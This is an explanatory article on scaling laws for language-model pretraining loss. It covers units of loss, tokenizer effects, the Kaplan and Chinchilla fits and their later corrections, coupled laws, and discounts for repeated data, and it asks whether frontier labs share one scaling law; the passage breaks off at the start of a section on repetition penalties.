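# Scaling laws for language model loss, and whether AI labs share them

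## What pretraining loss is and what a power law says about it

A scaling law for language models is an empirical formula relating a model's error in predicting text to the size of the model, the amount of text it trained on and the computation used in training. Researchers fit the formula to many small training runs and then extend it to runs that are too expensive to repeat. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and found that the error fell along smooth curves, with no sign of a bend at the large end.

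Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, have rarely published such curves for their own systems. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's measurements in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) and proposed using the same measure to compare developers. Twelve days later, Jared Kaplan, first author of the 2020 paper and now Anthropic's chief science officer, responded with Anthropic's curve. Both disclosures bear on an older claim that the labs all follow one scaling law and differ only in how much compute they can buy and how well they engineer their runs. Judging that claim requires knowing what the error is and which parts of the formula the labs would have to share.

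### From probabilities to loss

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are chunks of characters cut from the raw text by a separate program called the tokenizer. The cuts are uneven. In *Let's Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025), for example, the word "the" with its leading space is one token, as is the number 127, but the number 677 is two. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Its parameters are the adjustable numbers that determine those probabilities. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which an optimization procedure adjusts the parameters to give more probability to the tokens that actually come next. Reinforcement learning comes later and turns the raw model into a useful assistant. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend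 on this later stage.

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose each word is one token and a model, starting from "I", gives these probabilities (the numbers are made up) to the words that follow.

| Next token | Probability | Negative natural logarithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| really | 0.05 | 2.996 |
| like | 0.20 | 1.609 |
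| chocolate | 0.01 | 4.605 |

The right-hand column adds up to 9.210, and the average over three tokens is 3.07. That average is the cross-entropy loss. In general, for T tokens,

L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token | all tokens before it)

A token adds almost nothing to the sum if the model predicted it confidently, and a lot if the model gave it a low probability. Here, "chocolate" alone accounts for half of the total. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and dividing by ln 2 (about 0.693) converts nats to bits.

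Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, in this case e^3.07, or 21.5. The model's average loss was the same as if it had given each correct token a probability of 1 in 21.5. A perfect predictor has perplexity 1, and a model that spreads its probability evenly over a vocabulary of V tokens has perplexity V, as Raschka notes in a separate explainer. Kaplan and colleagues used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so an even spread would give a loss of about 10.8. "Log-perplexity", the label on OpenAI's chart, is another name for the loss.

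The loss can also be read as the size of a compressed file. A token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode for anyone who has the same model, and *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that standard coding methods come within a couple of bits of the sum of these lengths on long texts. The three tokens above would take 13.3 bits. This is why Pachocki describes pretraining as training a compressor.

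### When two losses are comparable

Loss depends on both the model and the text. Greene measured three sizes of Qwen3, a family of open models, on three texts, in bits per byte of raw text. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 0.60 on news articles from 2026, 0.56 on a papal encyclical from the same year and 1.87 on James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*. The 0.6-billion-parameter model scored 0.80 on the news articles. Switching from the news articles to *Finnegans Wake* therefore changed the larger model's score by more than six times the difference between the two models on the news articles, even though one model is 23 times the size of the other.

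The gap between two texts is fairly stable, though. Loss on *Finnegans Wake* was 1.31 bits per byte higher than on the news for the two smaller models and 1.27 higher for the largest. Kaplan and colleagues found the same pattern in 2020. Their models had a higher loss on text unlike the training data, but the gap stayed roughly constant as the models improved. Almost any text will therefore show the trend within one family of models. Comparing families trained on different data is much less safe, because a model trained on plenty of text like the test text gets a lower loss there without being better in general. Patel and Han (2026) gave up on loss for this reason in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, which compares models trained on different years' datasets. They scored the models on ten benchmarks instead, accepting more noise.

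The text must also be new to the model. Models memorize training examples, so the loss on those examples can keep falling after the loss on new text has stopped. Researchers therefore keep a held-out set, which they exclude from training and use only for measurement. Kaplan and colleagues reserved 660 million of their 22.9 billion tokens. *Byte Language Models* (2026) uses a public set of 18,523 documents that includes web pages, books, code, scientific papers and Wikipedia. OpenAI's set comes from its own codebase, according to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis by the evaluation group METR. Private code is less likely to appear by accident in text scraped from the web, but outsiders cannot run their own models on it.

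Loss per token also depends on the tokenizer. Suppose a second tokenizer splits "chocolate" into "choc" and "olate", and a second model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.0125 and 0.8. Their product is 0.01, the same probability the first model gave the whole word, so both models assign the same probability to the sentence. But the second model's loss averages the same 9.210 nats over four tokens instead of three, which makes its loss 2.30 and its perplexity 10, less than half the first model's 21.5.

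The remedy is to divide by something that belongs to the text. *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (2019) puts the principle this way: the information in a test set is the same however one segments it. Bits per byte is the total in bits over the number of bytes, or equivalently

bits per byte = (tokens / bytes) × (loss in nats per token) / ln 2

The three predicted words take up 22 bytes with their spaces, so both models score 13.3 / 22 = 0.60 per byte. The correction can be large in practice. Kaplan and colleagues' 96 gigabytes of text averaged about 4.2 bytes per token, and a tokenizer with longer tokens would have raised the loss per token for the same quality of prediction. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays a concern that OpenAI's chart may not adjust for the new tokenizer introduced with GPT-4o. The new vocabulary is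 about twice as large, so a missing adjustment would tend to make the later models look worse than they are.

Bits per byte is not perfectly neutral either. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, scored untrained models that spread their probability evenly over the vocabulary. Although these models have learned nothing, their scores vary with vocabulary size. A larger vocabulary means fewer tokens per byte but more bits per token, and the two effects don't cancel. On English web text, the score is best at a vocabulary of about 24,000. Two released tokenizers with the same vocabulary size of 200,000 differed by 0.88 bits per byte before any training. Untrained models can't show how much of such a difference survives trillions of tokens of training. Schaeffer and Koyejo also looked at one network that other researchers had trained with 85 different tokenizers.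 The correlation between bits per byte and benchmark scores was weak, from −0.30 to +0.02 on four benchmarks. A small gap in bits per byte between two labs with different tokenizers is therefore thin evidence about which has the more capable model. Bits per byte is still the right unit for comparing how well models predict the text, because it gives identical predictions identical scores.

Loss also depends on smaller details, such as how much preceding text the model sees before each prediction. OpenAI's and Anthropic's published curves use different text and different units. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's caution that readers can compare the curves' shapes but not their heights.

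### A power law with a floor

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. Kaplan and colleagues fitted the whole loss this way, and in their fit each doubling of the parameter count N cut the loss by about 5 percent. A curve like that heads for zero. Real text cannot follow it there, because even an ideal predictor would not know for certain which word comes after "I really like", and Kaplan and colleagues noted that the trend would have to flatten eventually. The version now in common use has a floor:

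L = E + A/N^α

E is the irreducible loss, which remains however large the model becomes. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, identify it with the entropy of natural text, the uncertainty that is really in the language. They fitted a formula with a second term of the same kind for the number of training tokens D:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The term in N is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and the term in D is the extra loss from training on a finite amount of text.

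Subtracting the floor E from the one-term law and taking logarithms gives log(L − E) = log A − α log N, which is a straight line on a log-log plot. The exponent α sets the line's slope, and the coefficient A sets its height. A lower A shifts the whole line down by the same distance, while a higher α makes it steeper, so the benefit grows with scale. If the floor is left in, the curve bends and levels off toward E, which readers can mistake for a breakdown of the law.

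The exponent determines how much more data it takes to halve the data term of the loss, B/D^β. If k times as much data halves the term, then k^β = 2, so k = 2^(1/β). Researchers have published both 0.28 and 0.37 as fits for β. At 0.28, halving the term takes 2^3.57, or about 12 times as much data. At 0.37, it takes 2^2.70, or about 6.5 times as much. The gap grows with further reductions, and cutting the term to an eighth takes about 1,700 times as much data at 0.28 and about 280 times as much at 0.37. A change in the coefficient B, by contrast, is equivalent to the same multiple of data at every scale. With an exponent of 0.28, lowering B by 10 percent is equivalent to using 1.46 times as much data.

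Because of the floor, these gains look small as a share of the total loss. If a loss of 2.00 consists of a 1.70 floor and a 0.30 data term, using twelve times as much data halves the data term and lowers the total to 1.85, a drop of 7.5 percent. Fitting a power law without a floor to those two points would give an exponent of about 0.03 instead of 0.28. Exponents from fits with and without a floor are therefore not comparable, even though papers use the same Greek letters for both.

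Kaplan and colleagues derived a rule of thumb for estimating training compute. For each token, the forward pass, which produces the prediction, takes one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many, or 4N. Training on D tokens therefore takes a total of C ≈ 6ND operations.

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their fit by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The rule gives 5.9 × 10²³ operations for this training run, which is within a few percent of the 5.76 × 10²³ they reported as the intended budget. The rule leaves out the operations used for attention, the step in which the model uses information from earlier tokens, and these increase with the length of the context. Under the rule, a budget fixes only the product of parameters and tokens.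 With 10²⁴ operations, a lab can train a model with 100 billion parameters on about 1.7 trillion tokens or one with 50 billion on about 3.3 trillion, and the two models will generally end at different losses.

### Four versions of the claim about labs

"The labs are on the same scaling law" can mean at least four things. They ask for progressively more.

1. The same form. Each lab's loss falls toward a floor along power-law terms, with constants of its own. A forecaster could extend one lab's curve from that lab's earlier runs but would learn little from it about anyone else's.
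2. The same exponents. The lines on the log-log plot are parallel. One lab may need half the compute of another to reach a given loss, and it will still need half after both have scaled up a thousandfold.
3. The same coefficients as well. The lines coincide, so equal compute, split equally well between parameters and tokens, buys equal loss. Anyone who knew the size of a lab's training run could read off the result.
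4. Differences that exist but soon vanish. At any moment some lab has a better training recipe, meaning a better combination of architecture, optimizer, data and settings, but the methods spread and the others catch up. This allows gaps that version 3 rules out. It is the most ambitious of the four in another respect, since it predicts how fast gaps will close in models that nobody has trained yet.

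Tokenizer differences make it harder to compare labs' coefficients than their exponents. Converting a lab's law from nats per token to bits per byte multiplies E, A and B by the same constant and leaves α and β unchanged. Measuring the training data in bytes instead of tokens changes B again, but not the exponents. Kaplan and colleagues warned that the scale constants in their fits depend on the vocabulary and have no fundamental meaning. Two labs' exponents can therefore be compared directly even when their tokenizers differ, provided that the laws have the same form and the texts are similar. Comparing coefficients requires running both labs' models on the same held-out text and converting the results to the same units.

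## Fitting loss against parameters and tokens

The exponents and coefficients that labs might share are estimates from small training runs. Each stage of estimation can introduce errors, and both of the field's founding studies contained mistakes that other researchers explained only years later.

### From small runs to a law

*ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) documents a current version of the procedure. The team runs a public platform for comparing model architectures and published fitted laws for two designs taken from the open models Qwen3.5 and OLMo3.

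The training runs used for a fit have to vary model size and token count separately, because a set of models that all get 20 tokens per parameter can hardly separate the effect of size from the effect of data. Wang and colleagues picked five compute budgets between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ floating-point operations (FLOPs) and trained several model sizes at each, so a larger model got fewer tokens. The runs at one budget form an IsoFLOP curve. Another option is to train a full grid, such as the Farseer grid that Li and colleagues published in 2025, which has 404 combinations of model size and token count. Most of its compute goes to the corner where the largest models meet the longest runs. In *Skaling* (2026), Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues propose leaving that corner out. They vary the amount of data only for the smallest models and the model size only on the shortest runs. These runs form an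 L along the two edges of the grid that need the least compute, and they take roughly a tenth of the compute of the full grid.

The learning rate and batch size then need tuning for each run, because their best values change with scale. The learning rate sets how far one update moves the parameters, and the batch size is the number of tokens the model processes between updates. In Wang and colleagues' fits, the best batch size for a given model grows roughly with the square root of the token count, while the best learning rate falls. They searched over both settings for every combination of model and budget, then fitted the main law to the lowest loss for each combination. Without tuning, the fit would mix the effect of size with the effect of settings that suit some sizes better than others.

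Researchers usually measure the loss on held-out text at the end of training. Wang and colleagues average it over eleven kinds of text, weighted equally. They compare only finished runs, because the learning rate normally falls in the last phase of training, and the ranking of two runs can reverse during that phase. Hoffmann and colleagues instead use the smoothed training loss, which is an unbiased estimate of the loss on new text as long as the model sees each token only once.

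The next step is to choose a functional form and search for its constants. A few failed runs could badly skew an ordinary least-squares fit, so both groups minimize the Huber loss of the errors in log loss, which grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones. The search can also get stuck at constants that fit better than nearby values but aren't the best overall, so Hoffmann and colleagues started it from a grid of 4,500 combinations.

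The last step is to freeze the constants and predict the loss of larger runs left out of the fit. Wang and colleagues trained four such models, with up to about ten times the largest compute budget in the fit, and every prediction was within 0.5 percent of the measured loss. These models had 9 to 13 tokens per parameter, similar to the models in the fit. The law was less accurate when that ratio changed. For a Qwen3.5-style model with a billion parameters and about 130 tokens per parameter, it overpredicted the loss in all eleven runs, by about 1 percent on average and up to 1.7 percent. The best learning rate was 3.6 times the predicted one. A different warmup schedule may explain part of the error, but accurate predictions at ten times the compute clearly don't establish that a law holds at ten times the tokens per parameter. An error of 1 percent on a loss of 2.5 is 0.025 nats, which is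 large if the law is used to compare two good training recipes.

### The designs of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan and colleagues trained most of their models for the same 250,000 updates, with the same batch of about 524,000 tokens and the same learning-rate schedule. A separate series of runs used subsets of the data as small as 22 million tokens. They counted a model's size without its embeddings, the tables of numbers that turn tokens and their positions into vectors, because the trend looked cleaner that way. When only model size limits the loss, their fit is L = (8.8 × 10¹³/N)^0.076. When only data limits it, the fit is L = (5.4 × 10¹³/D)^0.095. A single formula covers both cases:

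L = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) fits loss as L(N, D) = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^(α_D), where N is the number of non-embedding parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The fitted constants are α_N = 0.076, α_D = 0.103, N_c = 6.4 × 10¹³ and D_c = 1.8 × 10¹³. The formula has no constant term for irreducible loss, so the predicted loss approaches zero as N and D both grow. Because the outer exponent applies to the whole sum, the effect of adding parameters depends on the number of tokens, and the effect of adding tokens depends on the number of parameters.

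A lab with a fixed compute budget must trade model size against training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues found that the compute-optimal model size grows as C^0.73, where C is compute, which leaves C^0.27 for tokens. By this result, a lab with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as many tokens. Large models of the following years fit this advice. OpenAI's GPT-3, for example, had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

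Kaplan and colleagues also pointed out that their laws could not all hold indefinitely. With data growing so slowly as compute increased, the loss predicted from compute would eventually fall below the loss predicted from the amount of data. They estimated that the two curves cross at around 9 × 10²³ operations, a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, but warned that these numbers could be off by a factor of ten either way.

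Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the exponent a in N ∝ C^a in three ways.

- In the envelope method, they trained each model size for four different lengths, then found the run with the lowest loss at each of 1,500 levels of compute. A power law through those winners gives a = 0.50.
- In the IsoFLOP method, they fixed nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ operations, plotted final loss against model size for each, and fitted a parabola to find the bottom of the valley. The nine minima give a = 0.49. Czech and colleagues reported systematic biases in such parabolas in 2026, in work that *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) cites.
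- In the parametric method, they fitted all five constants of L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β to the final losses and worked out the exponent from them. This gives a = 0.46.

The parametric method needs one more piece of algebra, which also gives the best split for any budget. Since C ≈ 6ND, one can replace D with C/(6N), so that the loss depends on N alone. Setting its derivative to zero gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

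At the best split, making the model 1 percent larger would lower the loss by as much as adding 1 percent more tokens. Solving for N and D gives

N = G × (C/6)^(β/(α+β)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(α/(α+β)), where G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, parameters and tokens both grow with the square root of compute, and the ratio of tokens to parameters stays constant. If α is larger than β, the model term shrinks faster, so a growing share of the budget should go to data. The coefficients A and B affect the ratio of tokens to parameters but not how that ratio changes with scale.

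Hoffmann and colleagues tested the result at two scales. At 10²¹ operations, a model of the size they recommended (2.8 billion parameters) ended with a lower loss than one sized by Kaplan's rule (4.7 billion). The larger test, Chinchilla, used as much compute as Gopher, DeepMind's earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, but had a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the tokens. Chinchilla predicted every part of a large public text collection better than Gopher, and it scored 67.6 percent against 60.0 percent on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. This shows that Gopher was too large for its data. However, two runs at that scale give little evidence about whether 70 billion parameters was the best choice, and the estimates from the three methods had ranged from 40 to 70 billion.

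### Why the exponents disagreed

Exponents of 0.73 and 0.50 imply very different models at large scale. Hoffmann and colleagues suspected that the learning-rate schedule caused the discrepancy. Kaplan and colleagues had set the learning rate to decay over 131 billion tokens, so it had barely begun to fall when they evaluated models much earlier in training. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) tested this and other explanations with more than 900 training runs in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*. They first reproduced Kaplan's setup on models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, then made a series of corrections to it. On a large set of web text, the exponent fell as follows.

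| Setup | Exponent a |
| --- | --- |
| Kaplan's setup | 0.84 |
| Also count the output layer | 0.71 |
| Also shorten the warmup | 0.60 |
| Also match the learning-rate decay to each run | 0.57 |
| Tune the optimizer for each size, with no decay | 0.50 |

The output layer turns the model's internal state into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out when counting both model size and compute. This understates compute by about 10 percent for the larger models in the experiment and about 90 percent for the smallest, so the best model size appears to rise faster with compute than it does.

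Warmup is the opening phase of training, in which the learning rate climbs from zero. Kaplan's warmup lasted 3,000 updates, or 1.57 billion tokens, whatever the size of the model. At small budgets, this was more than the optimal number of tokens for the entire run. Small models needed extra data to get through the warmup, which made it appear that small budgets should go more toward data and large ones more toward parameters. Porian and colleagues set the warmup to one token per parameter instead.

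The fixed batch size also hurt small models. At 524,000 tokens per update, a small model reaches its best token count after a few hundred updates, which is probably too few. Kaplan and colleagues had noticed this and corrected for it by calculation, which lowered their exponent from 0.88 to the published 0.73. Porian and colleagues also reproduced that number, getting 0.72 when they used good settings for each model size but kept the old counting method and warmup.

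Learning rate decay, which Hoffmann suspected was the cause, changed the exponent by only 0.03, and the closest match to Chinchilla came from runs without decay. Decay lowers the loss, and more so at larger scale. But at a given budget, it lowers the loss about equally for large and small models, so the best model size hardly changes.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion almost entirely by algebra. In a model of fixed proportions, the embeddings grow with its width, while everything else grows with the cube of its width. Total size is therefore N + ωN^(1/3), where N is the number of non-embedding parameters, and Chinchilla's published model shapes give ω ≈ 47,500. When N is about 10 million, embeddings make up half the model. Pearce and Song put this expression into Chinchilla's law and simulated 20 models across Kaplan's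 range of sizes. With embeddings left out of the count, as in Kaplan's work, the best model size no longer follows a power law in compute. A power law fitted to the curve anyway has an exponent of 0.74 or 0.78, depending on which set of Chinchilla constants is used. Chinchilla's law therefore gives roughly Kaplan's exponent for small models when their embeddings are left out.

Counting explains less than half of the change in Porian and colleagues' stepwise account, whereas Pearce and Song consider it the main cause. But Pearce and Song set out to explain 0.73, the figure that Kaplan and colleagues had already corrected for batch size, and they did not examine warmup. Their experiments used five models with fewer than 5 million parameters, while Porian and colleagues worked at about the scale of Kaplan's study, so the stepwise account deserves more weight. The two groups agree that learning-rate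 decay was not the cause.

All of these errors shrink as models grow. The output layer becomes a negligible part of the model, any fixed warmup becomes a small part of training, and the loss becomes less sensitive to the optimizer's settings. This is why the errors distorted the fit so much. An error that raised every loss by the same amount would be absorbed by the floor or the coefficients, but one that fades with scale looks like a benefit of scale and makes the fitted exponent steeper.

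### Refitting Chinchilla

The disagreement among Hoffmann's own methods had a different cause. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of 245 runs from a chart in the 2022 paper. They read each run's size and compute from the position of its dot, and its loss, to within about 0.01, from the dot's color. After excluding five runs with extremely few tokens per parameter, they fitted the same formula to the remaining 240 and got clearly different constants.

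The replication identified two faults in the original. The search for the best constants stopped too early because the program averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. One of the 2022 paper's lead authors confirmed this. The paper also printed rounded constants. The data exponent was 0.2849 in the source files but 0.28 in print, which makes the data term about 13 percent too large at 100 billion tokens.

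An imagined training run of 10²⁴ operations, called the reference run, shows how much these faults matter. Its model uses all its parameters for every token and never sees a token twice. The allocation formula gives the run's best model size, token count and loss under each set of constants. Standard errors are in brackets.

| | Hoffmann, as printed | Hoffmann, unrounded | Besiroglu's refit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
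| E | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 (0.03) |
| A | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.0 (125) |
| α | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 (0.02) |
| B | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2,085 (1,293) |
| β | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 (0.02) |
| Best N for the reference run | 41 billion | 52 billion | 96 billion |
| Best D for the reference run | 4.0 trillion | 3.2 trillion | 1.7 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 98 | 62 | 18 |
| Loss of the reference run | 1.91 | 1.90 | 1.96 |
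| Best loss at 10²¹ operations | 2.33 | 2.30 | 2.31 |
| Best loss at 10²⁷ operations | 1.77 | 1.76 | 1.86 |

Rounding the constants is enough on its own to lower the best model size from 52 to 41 billion parameters. It also explains why the 2022 paper gives 40 billion as the parametric method's best size for Gopher's budget, even though the printed constants give 32 billion. The unrounded constants give 40 billion.

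The refit is the better guide to splitting compute between parameters and tokens. Extending Hoffmann's envelope and IsoFLOP methods to 10²⁴ operations gives between 80 and 90 billion parameters, close to the refit's 96 billion, and Chinchilla itself was trained at a similar ratio, 20 tokens per parameter. Kaplan's rule would have used about 1.2 trillion parameters for the same run and trained them on only 140 billion tokens. According to the refit, a well-split run could reach the same loss as Kaplan's with about an eighth of the compute.

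The choice between 41 and 96 billion parameters, however, hardly affects the loss. The 41-billion-parameter model is 0.006 nats above the best possible loss under the refit's constants, and the 96-billion-parameter model is 0.007 nats above it under the printed constants. Because the loss is nearly flat around its minimum, small errors in a fit can move the optimum this far. Such errors also raise the loss very little, so a lab can reasonably choose the smaller model, which is cheaper to run after training.

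At 10²¹ operations, inside the range of the experiments, all three sets of constants predict losses within 0.03 nats of each other. Beyond that range, the predictions depend more on each fit's floor, the loss that remains at unlimited scale. At 10²⁴ operations, the printed law predicts a loss of 1.91 and the refit predicts 1.96. Under the refit, reaching 1.91 would take about ten times the compute. From about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, the printed law predicts losses below 1.82, which the refit rules out at any scale.

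Measurements in the middle of the range can't settle this because the constants compensate for one another. At 100 billion tokens, the data term is 0.30 with Hoffmann's unrounded constants and a third lower, 0.20, with the refit's. Adding the floor, E, brings the totals to 2.00 and 2.01. The runs therefore determine the sum much more precisely than its parts, which makes it risky to quote E as the entropy of text or to compare one paper's B with another's. The split between parameters and tokens also remains uncertain, since Besiroglu and colleagues found the refit compatible with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for runs of 10²⁶ operations or more.

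### Additive and coupled forms

All three columns of that table assume the same formula, in which the model term and the data term simply add up. Under an additive law, doubling the data lowers the loss by the same amount for a small model as for a large one. Videau and colleagues checked this on the Farseer grid by estimating the slopes of the loss directly from neighboring runs, before choosing any formula. Over most of the grid, extra data helped larger models more. They propose

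L = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

With k = 1, this is the additive law. With k below 1, growth in either quantity makes growth in the other more valuable. Kaplan's 2020 formula already had an outer exponent, but it was tied to the other exponents. A footnote in the same paper gave a version with a free exponent, which Kaplan and colleagues did not adopt, for a theoretical reason they considered weak.

Wang and colleagues use the coupled form and collect the comparisons published so far, including one from OpenEuroLLM, a European project on open language models. The errors are average percentages, except in the OpenEuroLLM row, where the error is the root mean square error.

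| Runs | Where the error was measured | k | Coupled | Additive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Farseer grid | larger models with more data | 0.41 | 2.31% | 2.46% |
| Videau's own grid | larger models with more data | 0.31 | 0.70% | 5.17% |
| OpenEuroLLM | the largest model | 0.41 | 0.0056 | 0.0174 |
| Qwen3.5 design | runs used in the fit | 0.51 | 0.13% | 0.48% |
| OLMo3 design | runs used in the fit | 0.40 | 0.11% | 0.62% |

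The coupled form does better in every row, but some rows are weaker evidence than others. Wang and colleagues calculated their two rows on the same runs they had used for fitting, where an extra constant almost always helps. The difference on the Farseer grid is smaller than the spread between repeated fits, and the large improvement on Videau's own grid depends on three large runs. In another, more convincing test, Videau and colleagues sorted the Farseer runs into 14 groups by tokens per parameter, held out the eight runs in each group that used the most compute, and fitted every law to the smaller ones. The average error on the 112 held-out runs was 0.60 percent for the coupled law and 2.34 percent for the additive one. The additive law's error was highest, at 3.47 percent, between 10 and 40 tokens per parameter, the range where labs would look for the compute-optimal split.

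Li and colleagues built their grid to support a more flexible law, also called Farseer. It keeps a separate data term, B(N)/D^β(N), but lets both the coefficient and the exponent change with model size, for a total of nine constants. In the test with 14 groups, its error was 0.80 percent, lower than the additive law's and slightly higher than the coupled law's. Its error rose above 4 percent on both grids when the held-out runs had more data than any in the fit. Videau and colleagues tried several ways of fitting it, including Li's own, and concede that the difficulty of fitting nine constants may be part of the problem. They are also promoting a rival law, so an independent test would be more convincing.

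A forecaster who plans to keep tokens per parameter constant may need none of these formulas. A simple power law in compute with a floor may be enough, although it cannot help choose the ratio. Fitted separately to each of the 14 groups, it had an average error of 0.99 percent. Near the compute-optimal ratio, its error was 0.77 percent, compared with 0.88 percent for the coupled law.

Adding the terms is still defensible. Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that each part of the loss has its own cause: training that stops too soon, a network too narrow to represent everything it has learned, or a network with too few layers. They expect interactions between these causes to be minor corrections for large, well-trained models. In their analysis, additive formulas fit both the Chinchilla and the Farseer measurements well, though they left out the Chinchilla runs with too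 little training data, where an interaction should be easiest to see. Videau's results partly support this view. On the original Chinchilla measurements and on a version of the Farseer grid for code, k is between 0.77 and 0.90, and the two forms predict about equally well. The additive form is therefore good enough for the reference run, whose constants come from Chinchilla, but it seems to be a poor choice for newer grids.

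The coupled form also gives a lower estimate of the irreducible loss, E, than the additive form. E drops from 0.45 to 0.03 on the Farseer grid and from 1.75 to 1.14 on Videau's own grid. Videau and colleagues do not conclude that text has almost no irreducible loss. A smaller k makes the reducible loss shrink more slowly, which has much the same effect on the fit as a higher E, and none of their runs is large enough to distinguish the two.

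The formula for the best split stays the same, because whatever minimizes a sum also minimizes that sum raised to a positive power. But the fitted values of A, B, α and β, which determine the split, are different. On the Farseer grid, as compute grows, the best ratio of tokens to parameters falls under the coupled law but rises slightly under the additive law. At ten times the compute of the largest runs, the two ratios differ by about a factor of ten. On Videau's own grid, the ratio rises under the coupled law. The direction thus depends on the data and the architecture, so a lab can't safely take it from someone else's paper.

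### How bad fits show themselves

A reader can often spot a poor fit from the published paper alone.

- The errors form a pattern. On Videau's own grid, the additive law predicts too high a loss in two opposite corners and too low a loss in the other two. Random noise would not do that.
- The only evidence of quality is a high R², the share of variation that the fit explains. The additive law reached 0.992 on that grid and still missed the largest runs by 5 percent. Loss varies so much between tiny and large models that almost any smooth curve gets a high R².
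- Different methods give different answers on the same runs. By Besiroglu's reckoning, Hoffmann's parametric fit implied about 70 tokens per parameter, at a time when their other two methods and Chinchilla itself pointed to about 20.
- The uncertainty is implausibly small. Hoffmann and colleagues gave a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the parametric exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval so narrow would take around 600,000 training runs.
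- A handful of runs controls the constants. When Besiroglu and colleagues put the five excluded runs back, B rose from 2,085 to 12,530, with a standard error of 61,650.
- The exponent depends on which runs go into the fit. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the cheapest, middle and most expensive thirds of their best runs separately and got different lines. The bend suggested that even their recommended models might be too large at high compute.
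- The best runs sit right at the limit of some fixed setting, as Kaplan's small models did with the warmup.
- The lowest loss at each budget does not follow a smooth trend. In Porian's experiments, a power law with a floor extrapolated well only after the optimizer had good settings at every size. It then correctly anticipated the loss of a 901-million-parameter model trained with about three times the compute of the next largest budget.

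## Correcting for repeated data

The laws in the previous section treat all D training tokens as fresh text. The reference run needs 1.7 trillion of them, and a lab that doesn't have that many, especially after strict filtering, can train on the same text several times. Each pass is an epoch, so R epochs over U unique tokens give D = RU training tokens. The model can still learn from a second pass, but it can also overfit, meaning it memorizes details of its training text and gets worse at predicting new text. Researchers have accounted for repetition in the law either by discounting the repeated tokens or by adding a penalty for them.

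### Discounting repeated tokens

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, some of them for as many as 1,500 epochs. In Hoffmann's law they replaced D with the effective data D′, the amount of fresh text that would be worth as much as the repeated text. They assumed that each repeat of a token is worth a fixed fraction of the one before, so the values add up as a geometric series. Its sum is approximately

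D′ = U × [1 + R* × (1 − e^(−(R−1)/R*))]

Muennighoff and colleagues count only the passes after the first, which is R − 1 in the notation used here. Their fitted decay constant R* is 15.4 extra epochs, or 16.4 epochs in all. By this formula, two epochs are worth 1.97U fresh tokens, four are worth 3.73U and sixteen are worth 10.6U. The total never exceeds 16.4U, however many epochs are run. After 16.4 epochs, the repeated tokens have been worth 63 percent as much as fresh ones on average, and the next repeated token is worth 37 percent as much.

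The paper's best-known finding is that training for about four epochs (three repeats) is almost as good as training on fresh data. The largest test used a model with 8.7 billion parameters and 178 billion training tokens. Four epochs over 44 billion unique tokens gave a loss only 0.5 percent higher than a single pass over fresh text. A model half that size could also train for about four epochs before its scores on 19 language tasks dropped significantly.

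The constant 15.4 should be used only with a second discount, which Muennighoff and colleagues applied to parameters because a model can be too large for its data. Parameters beyond the compute-optimal number for U tokens lose value in the same way as repeated data, with a constant of 5.3. When they discounted only the data, R* dropped to 2.9, which makes four epochs worth 2.87U instead of 3.73U. The fit was only slightly worse (an R² of 0.74 instead of 0.78). A forecaster who uses 15.4 without the discount on parameters will therefore underestimate how much value data loses when it is repeated.

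### Charging a penalty

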